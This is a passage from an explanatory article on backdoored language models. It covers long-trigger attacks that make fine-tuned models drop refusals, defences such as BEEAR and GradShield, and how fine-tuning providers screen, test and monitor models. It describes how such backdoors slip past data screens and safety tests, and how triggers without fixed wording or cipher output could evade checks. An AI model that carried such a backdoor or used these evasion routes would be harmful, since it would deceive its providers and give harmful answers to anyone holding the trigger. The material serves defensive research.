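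Zhang and colleagues used 208 AdvBench requests and a judge model with almost the same scoring rules as the original study. They re-aligned the models on 300 clean examples from Cao and colleagues' data, apparently for three passes, the same number the Llama models had received at level 1. At that level, the trigger had still worked on 91% of requests in the original 7B Llama model. It worked on only 14.4% in Llama 3.1 8B, a much worse result for the attacker. The Gemma result is weak evidence about persistence because the backdoor hardly worked in that model even before re-alignment.

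The November tests support the claim that long triggers outlast conventional backdoors. Re-alignment cut a conventional backdoor from 95.2% to zero in Llama 3.1 8B and from 99% to 1.4% in Qwen3.5 9B. The long trigger survived better in both models, though only slightly better in Llama. Neither team measured how far its triggers moved the activations, so the tests cannot show whether similarity explains the gap between the two models.

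### Repairing the shift instead of the requests

If re-alignment fails because it doesn't train the model on the activations the trigger produces, a defender could try to train on those activations without knowing the trigger. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) describe such a repair in *BEEAR*. They compared activations with and without the trigger in several backdoored models and found that a given trigger shifted them in roughly the same direction whatever the request. A defender can therefore search for a harmful shift inside the model, which is easier than guessing the trigger's words.

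BEEAR alternates between two steps. In the search step, the weights $\theta$ stay fixed while the defender looks for one shift $\delta$ that, when added to a layer's activations, makes the model start to comply with many different harmful requests:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\ell_\theta(x_i,\delta,h_i) - \ell_\theta(x_i,\delta,s_i)\right]$$

Here $x_i$ is a harmful request, $h_i$ is the start of a compliant answer, and $s_i$ is a refusal. The loss $\ell_\theta(x,\delta,y)$ is low when the shifted model is likely to give answer $y$ to request $x$, so the best shift makes compliance likely and refusal unlikely.

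In the repair step, the defender keeps that shift in place and trains the weights until the model refuses anyway:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_\theta(x_i,\delta^*,s_i) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell_\theta(p_j,0,q_j)$$

The second sum covers ordinary requests $p_j$ with good answers $q_j$ and no shift, which helps the model stay useful. The defender then searches for a new shift in the repaired model and repeats the process. The defender needs access to the weights, but not to the trigger or the attacker's data. In the original tests, BEEAR cut the success rate of backdoors planted during reinforcement learning from over 95% to under 1%.

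In November, Zhang and colleagues found that BEEAR also worked well against the long trigger, reducing attack success from 97.1% to 3.8% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 98.6% to 7.7% in Qwen3.5 9B. The Qwen result is the best evidence so far for the activation explanation, because ordinary re-alignment had barely weakened this backdoor, while BEEAR, which targets shifted activations, nearly removed it. However, BEEAR also used different data, including about 400 harmful requests, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of targeting activations. Re-alignment worked better against the conventional backdoor in the same Qwen model, which still succeeded on 58.7% of requests after BEEAR but on 1.4% after re-alignment.

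The May results were mixed. On AdvBench, BEEAR cut the long trigger's success rate from 52% to 0% in the base Qwen model and from 21% to 1% in the instruction-trained one. In the 3B base Llama it cut the rate only from 88% to 55%, and in the 1B model it made almost no difference. Li and colleagues took the refusals for the repair step from the model's own answers, and they suggest that BEEAR has little to reinforce in a model that doesn't refuse reliably. In the instruction-trained Llama, there was little to fix. The backdoor had worked on 82% of requests in the re-alignment test, but here it worked on only 2% before the repair and 4% after it.

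Li and colleagues also tried two repairs that edit the weights without further training. Safe LoRA adjusts the fine-tuned weights towards the direction the original safety training moved them. It lowered attack success in four of the five models, but only from 80% to 70% in the instruction-trained Llama. Antidote deletes the weights that contribute most to harmful answers. It cut attack success from 84% to 44% in the same model, but made the 3B base Llama less safe by raising its compliance with harmful requests without the trigger from 4% to 88%. Newer backdoors resist more of the available repairs than the long-trigger attack does.

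## What the attack means for fine-tuning services

Cao and colleagues planted their backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo as customers of OpenAI's fine-tuning API, without access to the weights. The file they uploaded contained openly harmful requests with full answers, and any checks OpenAI ran at the time did not stop it. How much this matters depends on who wants the backdoor and who uses the model.

### Who would want a hidden trigger

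A customer might want harmful answers for their own use from a model whose weights they can't get. If the provider tests models before releasing them, an openly unaligned model would fail, so this customer needs stealth. They have little need for persistence, because they won't repair their own model, and OpenAI and Microsoft say they block models that fail their tests, but neither says it retrains them. The customer uses the answers to harm other people, and the provider unknowingly helps.

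A supplier might instead pass a backdoored model to a company that doesn't know about the trigger. The backdoor must be both stealthy and persistent, because the company may test the model and then train it further. Anyone who knows the trigger can then get harmful answers from the company's service, which harms both the company and the public. The supplier's gain is less obvious, because someone who only wants harmful answers can unalign an open model with an hour of computing. The supplier must want something more, such as answers at the company's expense or a public scandal.

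An honest customer can also end up with a backdoor if someone else has slipped poisoned examples into the data they collected, which makes the customer and their users the victims. Stealth matters here because both the customer and the provider may test the model, and persistence matters if the customer trains it again later, which OpenAI's API allows. This attack is harder than the one Cao and colleagues tested, because they wrote the whole dataset and this attacker controls only part of it. The amount of clean data may not be much of an obstacle, since Souly and colleagues found that it hardly affects whether a model learns a backdoor. But the attacker would probably have to supply the refusals too, because a shop's customer conversations are unlikely to contain any.

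### What a data screen could see

*Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) lists three chances for a provider to catch a backdoor: filtering the training data, testing the trained model and moderating its use. The long-trigger file for GPT-3.5 Turbo is a useful test case. Of its 440 examples, 20 paired a triggered request with a harmful answer.

Microsoft sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. Its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a screen that checks uploaded data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm before training starts. If the screen finds content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer learns which categories were responsible. That message would help an honest customer whose data had been poisoned.

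OpenAI evidently screens uploads too, but its criteria are unclear. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer complains that OpenAI rejected a harmless dataset as an "unsafe training file" and asks for an explanation. Another says that OpenAI blocked a dataset a month after accepting it.

The 20 harmful answers in the test file are in plain language, so a competent screen should flag at least some of them. But Microsoft's four categories might not cover them all, because some AdvBench requests are for ways to commit crimes such as hacking. The file for the Llama models would have been harder to screen, since its compliant answers only agreed to help. A screen would have had to rely on the requests, and harmful requests also appear in legitimate safety training data.

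Cao and colleagues did not test their data against advanced screening, and they leave open whether an attacker could plant the backdoor without any harmful data. Later work suggests that screening may have limits. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, showed that training data can pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses and still make a small model misaligned. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that clean data can strengthen a poisoned set that has little effect alone, so a provider that judges each example separately can miss the danger. Both results come from small models, and neither team was trying to reproduce the attack on refusals described here.

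### Filtering by effect

A provider can also judge an example by what it would do to the model. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, describe a filter of this kind for fine-tuning services. It works in four steps:

1. The provider fine-tunes the model on the whole upload and runs a safety test. If the model passes, the provider releases it and does no filtering.
2. If the model fails, the provider gives every training example a harmfulness score.
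3. The provider fits one or two bell curves to the scores, uses them to choose a threshold, and removes the examples above it.
4. The provider trains the original model on the remaining examples and tests it again. If the model is still unsafe, the provider lowers the threshold. If it has become safe but lost too much usefulness, the provider raises it.

The score for an example $x$ is

$$h(x) = g\big(\nabla_\theta L(\theta_0, x)\big) \cdot \nabla_\theta S(\theta_0)$$

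Here $\theta_0$ are the original weights and $L$ is the loss on the example. $S$ measures how much more likely the model is to start its answer to a harmful test request with "I", as in "I can't help", than with "Sure". The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises a quantity fastest, and $g$ is the adjustment that the training algorithm makes to the gradient before using it. Training moves the weights against the gradient of the loss, so a high score means that training on the example would push the model away from refusal.

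Suppose a model has only two weights and $S$ has the gradient (2, 1). A harmful example with the adjusted loss gradient (3, 1) scores 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. Training on it would lower both weights and make refusal less likely. A recipe with the gradient (1, −2) scores 0, so training on it would leave $S$ about the same.

Hu and colleagues tested the filter on Llama 3.1 8B with 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 examples of one harmful type. They compared it with OpenAI's moderation tool and with Llama Guard, a model from Meta that classifies harmful text. The table gives attack success rates after fine-tuning, without any trigger.

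| Harmful examples | No filter | OpenAI moderation | Llama Guard | GradShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests with direct answers | 98% | 75% | 7% | 1% |
| Conversations from an Anthropic red-teaming set | 16% | 21% | 11% | 6% |
| Examples that change the model's identity, with nothing openly harmful | 75% | 29% | 53% | 1% |

GradShield did best in every row and barely reduced performance on the summaries. A screen can also miss a lot of openly harmful data. In the first row, OpenAI's moderation tool left in enough harmful examples to unalign the model almost as badly as without filtering.

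The filter worked less well when harmful examples made up much of the upload. At a share of 10% or 30%, one round of filtering cut attack success to 1% or 2%. At 50%, attack success was still 26% after one round and fell to 1% after a second. At 90%, it was 95% after one round and 25% after two. The backdoor file had a lower share of harmful examples than any of these, which should make filtering easier.

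But GradShield would probably never examine that file. The backdoored GPT-3.5 Turbo refused every harmful test request without the trigger, so it would pass the safety test in step 1 and the provider would release it. Hu and colleagues explicitly leave out backdoors that pass the safety test.

A provider could score every upload regardless of the test result. Scoring takes about as long as one pass of training, so it would add roughly 25% to the training time of a four-pass job. It might well work, because the scores come from the original model, in which the trigger has no special meaning yet. An example that pairs a harmful request with compliance could score high whether or not it contains the trigger. But a long trigger changes the model's activations considerably and might change the gradients too. Hu and colleagues did not test this, although doing so would take fairly little compute.

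### Safety tests and the uploaded file

According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, OpenAI tests the model after training for 13 categories of harm, including hate, self-harm instructions and advice on illegal acts. Each category has its own threshold. If too many answers fail in any category, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories were responsible. Microsoft simulates conversations with the new model, checks for the same four kinds of harm as in its data screen, and records only whether the customer may deploy the model.

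Neither test would be likely to catch the backdoored GPT-3.5 Turbo, however many categories it covered, unless the requests contained the trigger.

The provider has an advantage over someone who downloads a finished model, because the uploaded file contains the trigger. Guessing the trigger is nearly hopeless, but text that recurs in 20 of 440 examples is easy to find. The provider could add such text to its own harmful requests and check whether the model still refuses. Neither company describes a test like this.

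Many honest customers put the same instruction in every example, so recurring text is not suspicious in itself. Testing their model with that instruction would show how it behaves in actual use. An attacker could evade a search for repeated phrases by using a trigger with no fixed wording, such as a topic.

Providers also have a commercial reason not to make their tests too strict. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reports that the same dataset and settings that had once produced an acceptable model now produced one that failed. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this. Every harmless job that a provider blocks wastes somebody's time and money, and the customer may have no way to find out what was wrong.

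### Monitoring the model in use

The trigger hides the backdoor during tests, but when an attacker uses it, the model writes harmful text in ordinary language. A monitor that checks outputs can detect that text without any information about triggers. If it also checks inputs, it can detect when the model fully answers a harmful request. This is much stronger evidence of a problem with the model than the request alone, because people often send harmful requests to safe models. BEAT, which looks for triggers in inputs, has too uneven a record to replace this kind of check.

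OpenAI says in *Safety checks* that it runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models. If its monitoring flags possible abuse, OpenAI may hold back an answer while it runs further checks, and if the answer fails them, the user receives nothing. OpenAI can also block individual users, so if a company has unknowingly deployed a backdoored model, OpenAI can block the person who sends the trigger without blocking the company's other users.

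An output monitor is therefore the most promising of the three checks against the backdoor that Cao and colleagues built. It still has to detect the harmful content, and an attacker can make that harder. Hu and colleagues mention an earlier fine-tuning attack that hid harmful content in cipher and evaded standard safety checks. An attacker could in principle combine the two methods, although a model that answers in cipher would do little to embarrass a company in public.

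### Who still sells fine-tuning

OpenAI is closing the fine-tuning service that Cao and colleagues attacked. On 7 May 2026, it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July, it also excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Active customers can create jobs until 6 January 2027. OpenAI gave no reason for the closure in its notice.

Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI will retire GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, two of the three models it still lists for this kind of fine-tuning, on 14 January 2027, eight days after the last fine-tuning jobs. A backdoor in a fine-tuned version of either model will then stop being a problem on OpenAI's platform, even if nobody has found it.

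Other companies still sell the service. In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) was advising customers on fine-tuning models with reinforcement learning, and gave OpenAI's o4-mini as an example. A year earlier, Microsoft had added fine-tuning for Llama 4 Scout, whose weights Meta has published (*Announcing new fine-tuning models and techniques in Azure AI Foundry*). Microsoft's page on safety evaluation lists only GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4, so it does not show whether customers' versions of Llama go through the same checks.

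### When the attacker has the weights

Stanford HAI (2024), a university institute for AI policy and research, argued that a closed model with a fine-tuning API is much closer in risk to an open model than policymakers assumed. That is a fair description of how easily customers could remove refusals in 2023, but the two differ more in what happens afterwards. A provider can inspect the training data, monitor the model's answers and withdraw the model, whereas someone who has the weights can train on any data on their own computer without anyone else seeing the data or the outputs.

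Someone who wants harmful answers from an open-weight model has no safety test to pass, so plain unalignment is enough, and a trigger would only make the model less convenient to use. A backdoor in an open-weight model is useful mainly for deceiving other people, either by giving them a modified model or by poisoning the data they train on.

An attacker can spread a backdoor without distributing a whole model by using an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how an existing model behaves. Many people share adapters, and Li and colleagues describe an attacker who publishes a backdoored one on a sharing platform and waits for others to download it and merge it into their own models. An attacker can also edit a model's weights directly, without any training data, but Li and colleagues found that edits that worked on older models had less effect on recent open ones.

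Someone who receives such a model or adapter usually doesn't have the training file, so unlike a provider, they can't search it for the trigger. They do have the weights, so they can re-align the model or try BEEAR, though neither works reliably on every model. If they run the model as a service, they can also monitor its answers, as OpenAI does. An honest user who trains an open model on collected data has both the file and the weights, and can use a filter like GradShield themselves. In both cases, the checks happen only if the user knows about them and makes the effort.
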